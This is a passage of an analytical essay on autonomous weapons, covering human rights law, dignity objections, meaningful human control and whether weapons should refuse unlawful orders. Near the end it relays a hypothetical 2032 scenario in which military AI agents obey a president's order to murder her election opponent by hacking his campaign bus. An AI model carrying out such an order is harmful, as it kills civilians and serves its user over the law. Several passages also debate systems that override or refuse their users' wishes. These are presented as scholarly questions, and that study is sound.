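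His argument is also about force against people. If police software automatically brings down a drone heading for an airport, it does not target anyone, and the right to life matters mainly because debris might hit somebody. The two standards for killing people also sometimes agree. A civilian who is firing into a crowd during a war may be a lawful target under IHL because he is taking a direct part in hostilities, and a police officer might lawfully shoot him too. But the officer must first consider whether less force would work, and must stop once the civilian puts down the gun.

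Human Rights Watch's *‘Killer Robots’ Threaten Human Rights During War, Peace* (2025) lists other rights at stake besides the right to life: peaceful assembly, privacy, non-discrimination and the right to a remedy. A drone over a demonstration would have to tell a peaceful protest from a violent one, and developing and training such weapons would require mass surveillance. The privacy objection is persuasive for software that recognises people but weak for a library of radar signatures. The right to a remedy is more widely relevant, because under human rights law states are expected to investigate suspicious deaths. In Case A, the mistaken strike on a civilian object, an investigation could at least establish whether the staff took the precautions they claim, even if it led to no compensation.

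### When both bodies of law apply

In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that the right not to be arbitrarily killed under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights also applies in hostilities. It rejected some states' argument that the Covenant applied only in peacetime. But it left the test of what is arbitrary in hostilities to the *lex specialis*, the more specific law made for the situation, which in this case was international humanitarian law (IHL).

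Article 6 therefore adds little to the standard of conduct for an ordinary battlefield strike. The commander who attacks the bathing soldiers in Case D does not violate their right to life if IHL permits the attack. But an attack that breaks the rules on targeting can also violate human rights. Heyns (2017), a legal scholar and former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that force by machines unable to target properly would be "arbitrary" for this reason. Human Rights Watch likewise accepts that distinction and proportionality can determine what counts as arbitrary in war. On this approach, the commander in Case C, who orders attacks on civilian vehicles, violates both bodies of law.

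Shany and Shereshevsky describe a slightly more complicated method, in which lawyers first try to interpret the two sets of rules so that they fit together, and give priority to the more specific one only if this fails. Human rights law matters more the further a situation is from the fighting. Lawyers dispute which rules govern occupied territory, counter-terrorism operations and low-level conflicts, and sometimes whether an armed conflict exists at all. The Geneva Academy even holds that IHL would never be the only legal framework for autonomous weapons and would often not be the main one.

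Human rights law makes it harder to build a weapon that "follows the law". A munition that drifts from the front line over an occupied town may detect the same kind of armed man in both places, even though the legal standard for killing him has changed or become uncertain. Because no sensor can measure whether an armed conflict exists, the munition's users have to determine which law applies before they launch it, and choose the area and target profile accordingly.

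Another dispute is whether human rights treaties protect people a state attacks abroad. The Covenant obliges each state to respect the rights of everyone "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States has traditionally read this as requiring both conditions, which would mean it owes people in other countries nothing under the treaty. The Human Rights Committee holds that either is enough, and in General Comment 36 it extended a state's duties to people abroad whose right to life its military activities directly and foreseeably affect. In *Banković* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights, applying a different treaty, rejected claims over NATO's bombing of a television station in Belgrade because bombing people from the air did not by itself bring them within the attackers' jurisdiction.

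The people on the bus in Case B could therefore have Covenant rights against the attacking state on the Committee's view but none on the American view, although IHL protects them either way. Nobody disputes that the border drone's operator owes the Covenant's duties to people on its own side of the border. Human rights law thus applies most clearly to autonomous weapons used in policing at home and least clearly to those used in a war on another state's territory.

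### Human rights law as the source of a duty of control

Shany and Shereshevsky think human rights law could still add an important duty in war, that of meaningful human control. In their narrow sense of the phrase, an operator must be able to intervene in the actual targeting decision at some point during the engagement. Designing the weapon or sending it out is not enough. The radar munition with no video link would not meet this requirement.

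They would prefer states to write such a rule into IHL, but they doubt states will do so soon. They also see dangers in deriving it from IHL's general principles. In 2009, the ICRC similarly relied on the principles of humanity and military necessity to argue for using the least harmful means even against lawful targets, and important states and commentators rejected the idea. Lawyers who read the principle of humanity broadly also make it easier for others to read military necessity broadly.

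Shany and Shereshevsky's alternative starts from the fact that IHL neither requires nor rejects human control. They argue that human rights law supports such control through the right to life and its connection with dignity. The two bodies of law do not conflict when only one of them addresses a question. Scholars already reason this way about privacy and data protection, on which IHL contains little, and treat human rights law as the more specific law there even during war. Shany and Shereshevsky propose to treat it as the more specific law on human control too, while IHL continues to govern distinction, proportionality and precautions.

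They acknowledge several difficulties. Hardly anyone has applied human rights law to targeting decisions during active hostilities, and states may not accept its use there. The duty itself is in doubt, because General Comment 36 raised questions about autonomous weapons without answering them. The right to life is also not absolute in its application, so a state might be able to justify an exception for a weapon that obeyed IHL better than soldiers do, though they think the state would bear a heavy burden in justifying it.

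The analogy with privacy is the weakest part of this argument. IHL has few rules about data but many about who may attack what, and states have discussed human control under the CCW for years without agreeing on a rule. The lack of a rule seems to reflect disagreement more than oversight.

The claim that the two laws do not conflict may also imply too much. An army can keep an operator in charge of every strike without breaking IHL. It can also capture enemy soldiers whenever possible without breaking IHL, so the same reasoning would require armies to follow the policing rule that lethal force is a last resort. Shany and Shereshevsky can answer that IHL already settles whether soldiers may kill enemy combatants but does not address the dignity of people whom a machine selects. That answer works only if selection by a machine is a distinct wrong.

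### Dignity, missiles and mines

Heyns asked two separate questions about autonomous weapons: "can they do it?" and "should they do it?" The first is about accuracy, and the second would remain even if the weapons were perfectly accurate. In his view, a person facing such a weapon "is reduced to being an object that has to be destroyed" and cannot make even a futile appeal to the enemy's humanity, because there is a machine on the other side.

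Other writers give different reasons why it is wrong to delegate killing to a machine. Asaro's *Human rights, automation, and the dehumanization of lethal decision-making* (2012) defends a duty, in peace and war, not to let an automated process initiate lethal force. He considers human judgement part of justice itself, so a machine that reached the right answer would still not have done justice to anyone. Human Rights Watch emphasises that a machine cannot value the life it takes. Shany and Shereshevsky base their argument on a soldier's freedom not to kill.

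An obvious reply is that missiles and artillery shells do not value their victims either, and a mine kills whoever steps on it without anyone having considered that person. Soldiers in a bunker cannot plead with a crew that launches a missile from 300 kilometres away. If death without a human encounter is undignified, much of modern warfare has been undignified for a century, and an autonomous weapon that recognised a surrender would be an improvement.

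Defenders can answer that a person chose the missile's target. This helps Asaro more than Heyns, because somebody judged that attacking the bunker was justified, but the people inside had no way to appeal to anyone. With an autonomous weapon, the user approves only a category, and software applies it to individuals whom no one has considered. The user of a mine also approves only a kind of event, such as pressure on a plate, so defenders of this view have to object to mines too. They can accept that, since most states have banned anti-personnel mines by treaty. But states did so mainly because mines maim civilians, often long after a war, so the ban is weak evidence for a right to a human decision.

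Shany and Shereshevsky also argue, drawing partly on the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, that people who program a weapon to attack lawful targets and then deploy it have made a decision too, and that it is unclear why their decision should count for less than that of a soldier at the front. One could answer that the soldier has the particular person in view, but a bomber crew attacking coordinates does not, so this test would distinguish close from distant killing rather than people from machines.

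The dignity argument is therefore most convincing where a person would otherwise have looked at the target and could have responded, as in policing, at a checkpoint or in Case D beside the river. It is less convincing against the radar munition, which selects an object, although that object's crew may die. It barely applies to a ship's gun firing at a missile.

If an autonomous weapon would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would, requiring a human decision also means that some people die who could have lived, and they too have dignity and a right to life. Human Rights Watch's Bonnie Docherty accepts that soldiers and police officers often commit egregious violations but argues that replacing them with machines would be worse. This is plausible if the machines make more mistakes, but if they make fewer, her argument depends on dignity outweighing the lives saved, a principle that appears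 in no text of human rights law.

The argument has less varied legal support than the number of documents suggests. Heyns helped draft a 2015 comment by the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights that read the right to life as a right to a dignified life. He and Shany were both members of the Human Rights Committee when it adopted General Comment 36, which includes the same idea. This overlap does not make the reading wrong, but the two comments and Heyns's article do not independently confirm one another.

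### What UN human rights officials now ask for

Human Rights Watch's April 2025 report described warnings about autonomous weapons from the UN Secretary-General and many UN bodies and experts. The General Assembly held its first meeting on such weapons the following month.

Türk became more specific in June 2026. He told the Human Rights Council, the UN's intergovernmental human rights body, that states must update legal frameworks "to require human control and ensure accountability", according to The Straits Times' *Robot weapons must not become ‘licence for atrocity crimes’: UN*. In the same speech he cited more than 1,000 civilian deaths from drone strikes in Sudan between January and May, a figure that does not distinguish autonomous drones from piloted ones.

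His November statement asked for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose functions and effects humans cannot fully understand, predict, explain and control. He considered a complete ban the appropriate response where states cannot rule out foreseeable risks of serious violations or unclear accountability. His position goes well beyond General Comment 36, under which a state could still show that its weapon complies.

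Türk also relied on a duty that receives less attention than dignity: a state must protect its population from killings by others, as well as refrain from arbitrary killing itself. In a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'*, he argued that states must therefore limit the spread of potentially lethal weapons for unauthorised use, and that banning anti-personnel autonomous weapons would be the most effective way to do so. This argument holds only if armed groups and criminals would obtain fewer of these weapons once armies gave them up, which depends on supply and enforcement. It does not depend on whether a machine can respect its victim.

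The High Commissioner's statements do not bind states, and their legal weight differs between policing and war. On policing, he applies the established rule of last resort to a new kind of weapon, so a government that disagrees has to dispute his view of what machines can do. On war, he is asking states to negotiate prohibitions because existing law does not clearly contain them.

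## Whether legal norms are among the reasons a weapon must track

Türk's demand for weapons that humans can control depends on what control means. For Shany and Shereshevsky, an operator has control only if they can intervene in the targeting decision during the engagement. Some philosophers use a wider idea, on which people can control a weapon that is already out of reach, provided its behaviour depends in the right way on their reasons. On this view, a commander can be in full control of a weapon that carries out a massacre, unless legal norms are among those reasons. If they are, a weapon that cannot respond to legal norms is out of control even when it does exactly what its user wants.

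### The responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. He argued that it would be unfair to blame the programmers, who may have warned the buyer that the weapon would sometimes choose wrongly, or the commander, who did not choose the target. He also argued that punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons. Andreas Matthias had already named this problem the responsibility gap in 2004, writing about learning machines in general.

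Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, distinguishes the worry that nobody appropriate is responsible for the harm from the worry that somebody is responsible but cannot be identified, perhaps because hundreds of people worked on the weapon. Veluwenkamp points out that even philosophers who deny that responsibility gaps exist need an account of control, because it matters that the right person has control.

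Sparrow's argument is strongest for a weapon whose behaviour its makers could not foresee. It has less force against the radar munition, because people chose the signatures it attacks.

### Guidance control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted engineers and institutions to prevent the gap from opening. They thought it was not enough to put a person "in the loop", since someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on controls very little. They took their account of what gives people control over their own actions from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 theory of moral responsibility.

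Fischer and Ravizza call the relevant kind of control "guidance control". It requires that the mechanism behind an action, meaning the process of decision that leads to it, meet two conditions. First, the mechanism must be moderately responsive to reasons, which means that in a wide enough range of circumstances, a person using it would recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on that reason. Agoraphobics who see that someone in the street needs help but cannot make themselves go out fail this condition. Second, the mechanism must be the person's own, which rules out brainwashing. People who knowingly settle an important matter by tossing a coin have made the coin part of how they decide, and cannot blame it for the result.

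This theory suits machines because it is compatibilist, meaning that people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes. If responsibility required a special human power to escape causation, people might not be responsible for any decision they handed to a machine. The theory requires no such power, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can treat the weapon as part of the mechanism through which people act, and ask whether people and weapon together meet the two conditions. They call their versions of these conditions tracking and tracing.

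### Tracking facts and reasons

The idea of tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. On Nozick's account, a person S knows a proposition P only if four things hold:

1. P is true.
2. S believes P.
3. If P were not true, S would not believe it.
4. If P were true, S would believe it.

The last two conditions concern what would happen in other circumstances, and condition 3 matters most. Suppose a tennis fan leaves the television during a final between Federer and Nadal. Rain stops play, and the broadcaster fills the time with last year's final between the same players. The fan comes back, sees Federer serving for the match, and switches off, sure that Federer has won this year. Later the real match resumes and Federer does win. The fan's belief is true and well supported, but it is not knowledge, because the fan would have held it even if Federer had lost.

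Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same test to how a weapon registers its surroundings. The system must register children at the target only when they are there, and must not miss them when they are. It must also be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", so that its behaviour would change if those reasons changed. If there are young men carrying explosives at the target instead of children, the people behind the weapon may have reason to attack, and a system that tracks both the facts and their reasons would behave differently.

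A system can give correct results without tracking anything important. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take an example from the computer scientists Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, in which a classifier learns to distinguish wolves from huskies in photographs. It does well only because most of the wolf pictures have snow in the background, so it would label a husky in the snow as a wolf. (Ribeiro and colleagues chose the training pictures to produce this flaw, to see whether people would notice.) To track wolves, the classifier would have to identify them correctly against many backgrounds.

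The radar munition has a similar weakness, because a radar's signature does not indicate who owns it. The results look perfect until the commander's own side captures an enemy radar, which the munition would still treat as a target. A good record therefore proves that a weapon tracks the relevant reasons only if the conditions varied in ways that matter to those reasons.

The problem can be fixed without making the weapon cleverer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven observe that designers of self-driving cars can give them separate lanes, so that a car that copes badly with cyclists never meets one. Likewise, a commander can send the munition only to a closed site where no civilian emitter or captured radar could be. This makes the whole arrangement of people, procedures, place and weapon respond better to the facts, even though the munition itself is no more discerning.

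### Tracing actions back to a person

Drunk drivers may be unable to control their cars when they hit someone, but they are still responsible because they chose to drink knowing that they would drive. Philosophers say that the responsibility traces back to the earlier choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea from one person's earlier choice and later act to many people and a machine. Their tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, both what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for its effects.

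One person has to meet both parts, the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. Suppose the programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that only the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they were poorly trained. Nobody intends misuse, yet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven see a responsibility gap because no individual meets both parts.

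Asaro wants a human decision close in time to each attack. Roorda, who defends NATO's targeting procedures, thinks commanders who follow them properly keep control even if nobody takes part in the final stage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take a position between the two. They agree with Roorda that control can work at a distance, but doubt that procedures alone guarantee it. A general would have to judge, among much else, whether the weapon can comply with the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software and whether its operators have enough training, and a rule requiring generals to know these things does not ensure that they do.

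It remains open how much understanding of a system is enough. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) asks whether knowing how a system usually behaves is enough or whether someone must understand its inner logic. He notes that the framework is deliberately vague on this point, to suit different kinds of system.

### Whose reasons, and the commander who wants a crime

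The definition of tracking requires only that the reasons be human. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include the reasons of designers, programmers, legislators and policy-makers as well as users, so a weapon could be under control while disregarding its operator. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* applies this view to cars and concludes that an engineer who wrote the software or a policymaker who regulated its deployment might count as controlling the system and share responsibility for what it does.

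This breadth creates a problem when these people want different things. Tracking does not determine whose reasons should prevail. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* concedes this and treats the choice as mostly a normative decision for society.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven test their account on a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway, in an unlawful attack, to gain a military advantage. They hold that this attack satisfies both tracing and tracking. The weapon does not respond to some important moral reasons, but it responds to the commander's reasons, even though they are wrong, and to the features of the environment that the commander cares about. The attack is deliberate, and the commander is to blame.

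Case C, the order to attack every vehicle, is at least as clear. If the commander had wanted to hit only radars, the profile and the strikes would have been different. On this account, the munition is under meaningful human control even when it kills civilians.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with critics such as Asaro that current robots fail the tracking condition, in particular because they "cannot track the reasoning required by international law". But if a weapon can satisfy tracking by following a commander's unlawful reasons, its inability to follow legal reasoning should not be enough to make it fail.

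One way to reconcile the two claims is to say that the law matters because users intend to follow it. The complaint about current robots concerns the reasons of the military personnel behind them, and most personnel presumably want to fight lawfully. A weapon that can't tell civilians from fighters fails to do what they intend. This reading is consistent, but it implies that two commanders could send identical munitions over the same busy road, causing the same explosions, and only one would have control. A scrupulous commander who wants to hit army trucks and spare civilian ones lacks control because the munition can't distinguish them, while a ruthless commander who is happy to hit both has it.

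This is less absurd than it sounds. A vandal who breaks the window he aimed at controlled the stone better than a child who breaks one by accident, and is more to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that meaningful human control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good. The result is disturbing only to those who expected human control to protect the people on the road, as many who call for such control do.

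Another possible solution is to specify which reasons are "relevant". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven grant that this means deciding which norms the system should follow. If legal norms are always relevant in war, the munition in Case C fails to track them, whatever its commander wants, but the earlier verdict on the knowing unlawful attack was then wrong.

Even leaving the law aside, that verdict is too quick. Whether a weapon tracks reasons depends on what would happen if those reasons changed, including after launch. If the commander in Case C decides against the strikes ten minutes after launch and there is no link to the munition, the strikes continue. The munition tracks only the reasons the commander had at launch. A bullet has the same defect, but for a second or two rather than two hours.

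### A scale from intentions to norms

*Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019), a paper about cars that switch between manual and automatic driving, arranges competing reasons on a scale from proximal ones, which are simple and close to the action, to distal ones, which are more general and further away. A driver may steer right for several reasons at once: to leave the motorway, to get home, to go to bed early and to do well at work the next day. The norms and values of a society, which a government expresses through laws, are more distal than the driver's own plans.

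A delay between a reason and the action does not change the order of reasons on the scale. In their example, someone on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars, which responds about 14 minutes later but still carries out that person's most immediate intention. For the radar munition, the command to launch and the loaded profile would be at the proximal end of the scale, followed by the plan for a safe air corridor, the aims of the campaign and, at the distal end, the laws of war.

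Mecacci and Santoni de Sio illustrate the scale with two rules. The system responds to a proximal reason only if that reason does not conflict with a more distal one, and if several reasons pass this test, it responds to the most proximal. In one of their examples, Lucy insists on driving by hand through fog, and her car lets her until it has to swerve around a wreck she has not seen. It then overrides her wish to steer because that wish conflicts with her more distal plan to get home safely. John reaches the same wreck and wants to drive on. His car pulls over, disables his controls and tells him to help, because a legal duty of rescue is more distal than his plan to go home.

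Applied to Case C, these rules would stop the munition from attacking the civilian vehicles, because the order conflicts with the law. This is surprising given the earlier verdict that a weapon used for a knowingly unlawful attack can be under control. The two papers do not quite contradict each other, because Mecacci and Santoni de Sio present their rules as one policy among several and leave the choice to public debate. Another policy might favour the user's freedom. The law's priority therefore comes from the chosen policy rather than from the idea of tracking.

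A reason's distance from the action doesn't explain why legal norms should take priority either. Suppose a government decides to empty a region by terror, while a local commander quietly plans to spare the villages. Because the government's policy is the more general and remote reason, the rules would have the munition carry it out against the commander's wishes. The laws of war should override this policy because they bind governments, not because they are more remote. Ranking reasons by distance would also override mercy. In Case D, a sudden reluctance to kill men bathing in a river is about as proximal as a reason can be, so any standing plan to destroy their unit would override it.

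Kozlovski objects that the scale assigns a value to each reason, when many reasons have no common unit. His example is an officer responding to a mutiny over unpaid wages, who has to consider justice, deterrence, reconciliation and the state of the unit. Software could give each of these a number and compute an answer, but the numbers would be invented. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio have a partial defence, because they say only the relative position of reasons matters, and ordering reasons requires no common unit. But an order does not help when a single norm requires people to weigh considerations against each other, as proportionality does.

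### Motives and good reasons

Veluwenkamp thinks the whole discussion has conflated two kinds of reason. A motivating reason is what a person acts on, which he treats as a mental state made up of a belief and a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. Someone who makes a mistake can have one without the other. If Alida takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes that it will rain, she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one. If she is right about the rain but fails to see that it counts in favour of taking an umbrella, she has a normative reason without the corresponding motivating one.

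The munition's cases include both kinds of mistake. In Case A, the staff made a factual mistake if they took a weather station for an enemy radar. In Case C, the commander knows that the vehicles are civilian but fails to treat this as a reason against attacking them.

Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons because its appeal comes from theories such as Fischer and Ravizza's, which cannot be about motives. Drug addicts act on motives, namely the desire for a high and the belief that the drug will bring one, but they cannot act on their good reasons for stopping. If following motives were enough for control, addicts and people under hypnosis would have it.

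On this reading, the munition in Case C fails to track because the civilians' status counts against the strikes regardless of what the commander thinks. But Veluwenkamp's argument does not quite establish this. The addict lacks control because he *cannot* respond to good reasons, whereas the commander could have. Fischer and Ravizza need this capacity to explain how anyone can be responsible for doing wrong. If control required responding correctly, no one would ever be in control of a crime they committed. If the mechanism is the commander and the munition together, it was capable of responding to the law until launch, because the commander could still have refused to attack. This seems a better reason than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's for concluding that the knowing unlawful attack is under control. It also means that people's capacity to respond to the law can provide the control,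 even if the munition has no such capacity.

The normative reading creates a further difficulty, which Veluwenkamp develops himself. Some moral theories hold that all normative reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that a reason for one person is a reason for everybody. Classical utilitarianism is the standard example: if a strike would reduce overall happiness, that counts against it for the commander, the programmer and the minister alike. An agent-relative reason refers to the person who has it, as when I should visit someone because she is *my* mother. Veluwenkamp's argument then runs as follows:

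- An account of meaningful human control should identify who is responsible when a system causes harm.
- According to its supporters, tracking plays an important part in this, because the people whose reasons the system tracks are the people in control.
- If all reasons are agent-neutral, no set of reasons belongs to the commander rather than the programmer, so tracking cannot single anyone out.

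The account is therefore incompatible with many moral theories, and Veluwenkamp sees three ways forward. Its defenders can deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but this rules out those theories. They can return to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, but then they can no longer use theories of individual responsibility to support the account. Or they can use tracking only to assess whether the system responds to the right reasons and facts, and use tracing alone to assign responsibility. Veluwenkamp prefers this last option. It gives a clear answer in Case C, which is that the munition fails to track what matters and the deaths trace back to the commander.

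In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) try to keep a link between tracking and responsibility. They discuss AI agents in general, using the example of a software secretary that handles an academic's correspondence. In their view, the reasons such a system should track are reasons a person has because of her roles. A confidentiality norm may rest on considerations that apply to everyone, but it binds the academic as a member of a particular institution, so the reasons are hers. They accept that this works only where somebody has such a role.

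Military law fits this proposal well, because it assigns duties by role and its ban on attacking civilians is agent-relative in form. The ban forbids commanders to carry out such attacks themselves, even in reprisal for attacks on their own civilians, rather than requiring them to minimise attacks on civilians worldwide. If legal norms are reasons in their own right, the difficulty about agent-neutral reasons hardly arises for them, but it does arise if the law matters only because obeying it tends to produce better results. Appealing to roles also has a drawback, because an officer's role includes following orders as well as the law.

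A system can also track too many good reasons. Kozlovski imagines a gambling addict who tells a self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. It is doubtful that the car should refuse, even though the trip is a terrible idea. A munition that responded to every normative reason might likewise decline a lawful attack because the tactics were poor. Kozlovski discusses a proposal by Siebert and colleagues to confine a system to a defined set of moral considerations. In war, the law is the obvious candidate for that set.

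### What kind of reason a law is

Whether a legal norm is a good candidate for a reason that a weapon must track depends on what it adds to the reasons people already have. Some laws create new reasons. A red cross on a roof gave nobody a reason to hold fire until states adopted it as a protective emblem in 1864. A weapon that tracked only what mattered morally before there were any conventions would miss that reason.

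The ban on attacking civilians is different, since killing them was wrong before any treaty said so. One could regard such a rule as evidence of moral reasons, summarizing what people have learned about them. A weapon would then follow the law only as a proxy for those reasons, and the proxy can fail, as snow failed as a sign of wolves. In Case D, the law permits the strike, but mercy is a reason against it. In *Killing in War* (2009), the philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that soldiers fighting for an unjust cause have no moral right to kill those who resist them, though the law gives both sides the same permission. If he is right, a weapon used for an unjust cause could track the law perfectly and still fail to respond to the moral reasons against killing.

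Joseph Raz offered a third view. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio cite him for the idea that norms, like plans, can be reasons that organise more immediate intentions. He is better known for the stronger claim, made in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), that some norms are exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. In his example, a commander orders a soldier to take a tradesman's van, and a friend gives the soldier good arguments for disobeying. The soldier thinks the order means he should not decide the matter on its merits, not that it outweighs his friend's arguments. Raz later argued that a directive has real authority over people when they would follow the reasons that apply to them better by obeying it than by judging each case themselves.

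The principle of distinction is an exclusionary norm, meaning that it rules out some reasons entirely. A commander may have a good argument that bombing a market would shorten the war, but the law does not allow that argument to count. The justification is plausible, because frightened and partisan people in a hurry will often misjudge when an atrocity is worth it. Software is not subject to fear, but it has so little grasp of what is at stake that it would have no better claim to make that judgment. An exclusionary norm also makes the designer's job easier, because a weapon does not need to be able to assess arguments for exceptions that nobody is allowed to make.

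Proportionality does not fit this pattern, because it requires attackers to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Raz's theory also does not settle every conflict in the law's favour. His soldier's exclusionary reason was an order, and the commander in Case C has given an order too. Putting the law above that order requires the further claim that a commander's authority ends where the law forbids the act. Military law generally sets this limit for manifestly unlawful orders. Raz also denied that laws automatically have the authority they claim, so the argument has to hold for each rule separately. It is strong for the ban on attacking civilians and weaker for rules that experts interpret differently.

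Raz's work also suggests a role for the user's intentions. He thought that reasons often leave several options open without making them equal, as when someone chooses between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Kozlovski argues that this is common and that the literature on tracking has neglected it. A commander may have three lawful targets and no decisive reason to attack one before the others. A weapon that tracks legal norms would still need to be told which to attack first, and the commander's intentions can properly decide that.

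### Starting from the law instead

Lawyers have mostly asked instead what human control must achieve for the law to work. In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof observed that the phrase "meaningful human control" had become popular partly because nobody had agreed on what it meant. She argued that existing humanitarian law sets a floor for any interpretation. On her view, states may demand more control than the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions already imply, but they may not define the phrase in a way that undercuts those rules.

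This removes the awkwardness of Case C. A definition that counts the munition as under proper control while its commander uses it to attack civilians would not meet the legal minimum, at least if "meaningful" is meant to signal that the use is acceptable. But that minimum is only as settled as the rules that set it. States that disagree about whether a commander must be able to recall a weapon will disagree about how much control the law already requires.

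In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (2020), the lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini argue that human control is needed because the human serves three functions. As a fail-safe actor, the human keeps a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians or causing excessive harm. As an "accountability attractor", the human meets the legal conditions for responsibility if a crime occurs. As a moral agent, the human ensures by being involved that a machine does not decide over people's lives. They want strong control as the default, with agreed exceptions for particular weapons and uses, such as defences against incoming projectiles.

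Their list explains why one person's presence can satisfy some demands for control but not others. In Case C the commander can readily be held accountable but cannot serve as a fail-safe, because nothing has malfunctioned and the danger comes from the commander. The fail-safe function protects civilians only if the human is more law-abiding than the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account has the same weakness, although they say explicitly that control does not guarantee good conduct. In the wider system they describe, other people can provide the missing check, such as a legal adviser who stops the order or a technician who refuses to load the profile.

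### The possible answers and their costs

The four cases show how far the candidate standards diverge. For each case, the table shows whether the munition's behaviour fits each standard if it strikes.

| Case | The user's actual wishes | Legal norms | All moral reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: civilian object mistaken for a radar | No | No | No |
| B: bus beside the radar, excessive harm | Depends on the commander | No | No |
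| C: order to attack every vehicle | Yes | No | No |
| D: soldiers bathing in a river | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

A weapon that tracks only its user's wishes is the easiest to specify, and in Case C it is clear whom to blame. But the people in the vehicles bear the harm. Anyone who accepts this answer has to rely on courts, superiors and the commander's conscience to uphold the legal norms that the weapon does not track.

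A weapon that tracked all moral reasons would take account of mercy and whatever else the law leaves out. But people disagree about morality much more than about the Geneva Conventions, so designers would have to build somebody's contested view into the weapon. Commanders would also find the weapon harder to predict, which would make their own legal duties harder to carry out.

A middle position is that legal norms are among the reasons to track. How demanding this is depends on what has to do the tracking. If it is the whole system of people and equipment, a simple munition can be acceptable when a careful staff uses it, and no software has to judge proportionality. Humanitarian law already requires something close to this. Fischer and Ravizza's theory also supports it, because control requires only that somebody in the system could have responded to the law. This approach fails when everyone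 in the chain agrees to commit the crime.

If the munition itself must track legal norms, it might still refrain from attacking in that situation. But it would need facts that its sensors often cannot supply, such as who owns a radar or how valuable a target is to the enemy that evening, and its makers would have to choose among competing interpretations of the law. These difficulties are smallest for rules that depend on something a sensor can reliably detect, like the emblem on a hospital roof, and greatest for proportionality. Since the commander in Case C already has control of the weapon, the case for accepting these difficulties has to rest on protecting people from whoever is in control.

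## Whether a weapon should refuse an unlawful order or spare a lawful target

Armies already have some protection against unlawful orders, because the people who receive them can refuse. An autonomous weapon does the work of some of these people, so in Case C, where the commander orders attacks on every vehicle in the area, the munition might have to take over their duty to refuse as well. In Case D, where enemy soldiers are bathing in a river, nobody has a duty to refuse. A human soldier is still free to spare the men, but a munition that fires on everything that matches its target description is unable to. A weapon "refuses" only in the sense that its designers have made it unable to carry out certain instructions, which doesn't require a conscience.

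### The soldier's duty

Every combatant has a duty to disobey a manifestly unlawful order, according to the ICRC's study of customary law. The rank of whoever gives the order makes no difference. American soldiers must disobey some orders even from the president, as O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues note in *Law-Following AI* (2025).

Criminal law supports this duty by restricting the excuse of following orders. Article 33 of the Rome Statute accepts the excuse only if the accused was legally obliged to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so the excuse matters mainly for war crimes. The earlier charter of the Nuremberg tribunal was stricter, treating orders as a possible reason for a lighter sentence but never as a defence.

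The best-known test of what "manifestly" means comes from an Israeli case. In October 1956, a border police commander ordered his men to shoot Arab villagers who broke a curfew, although many were out at work and did not know it had begun. At Kafr Qasim, the police killed nearly fifty people, including children, as they came home. Officers in several other villages had the same order but saved many lives by letting the workers pass. The military court that convicted the killers wrote that illegality flies over such an order like a black flag. Punishment was a weaker safeguard than refusal, since all the convicted men were free within a few years.

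In Case C, a staff member who hears "civilian ones included" has to refuse to load the profile. But an order to attack every vehicle in an area can be lawful, for example in a desert that contains only enemy armour. A technician who receives a file and a set of coordinates may be unable to tell which kind of order it is, whereas a soldier beside the road would see families in the cars. People still have a duty to refuse unlawful orders when the weapon is autonomous, but the last person to look at the situation does so earlier, when the illegality is harder to see.

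### Law-following AI

O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to require that AI agents refuse illegal actions even when their users order them. They define an agent as software that can do anything a human expert can do in front of a computer. They contrast law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which serve their users loyally and avoid crimes only when these would probably get the user into trouble.

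Their military example takes place in 2032. A president who is losing an election orders a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge, killing everyone aboard. A soldier would have had a duty to disobey the order because it required committing murder and attacking a civilian, but the agents were designed without any such constraint.

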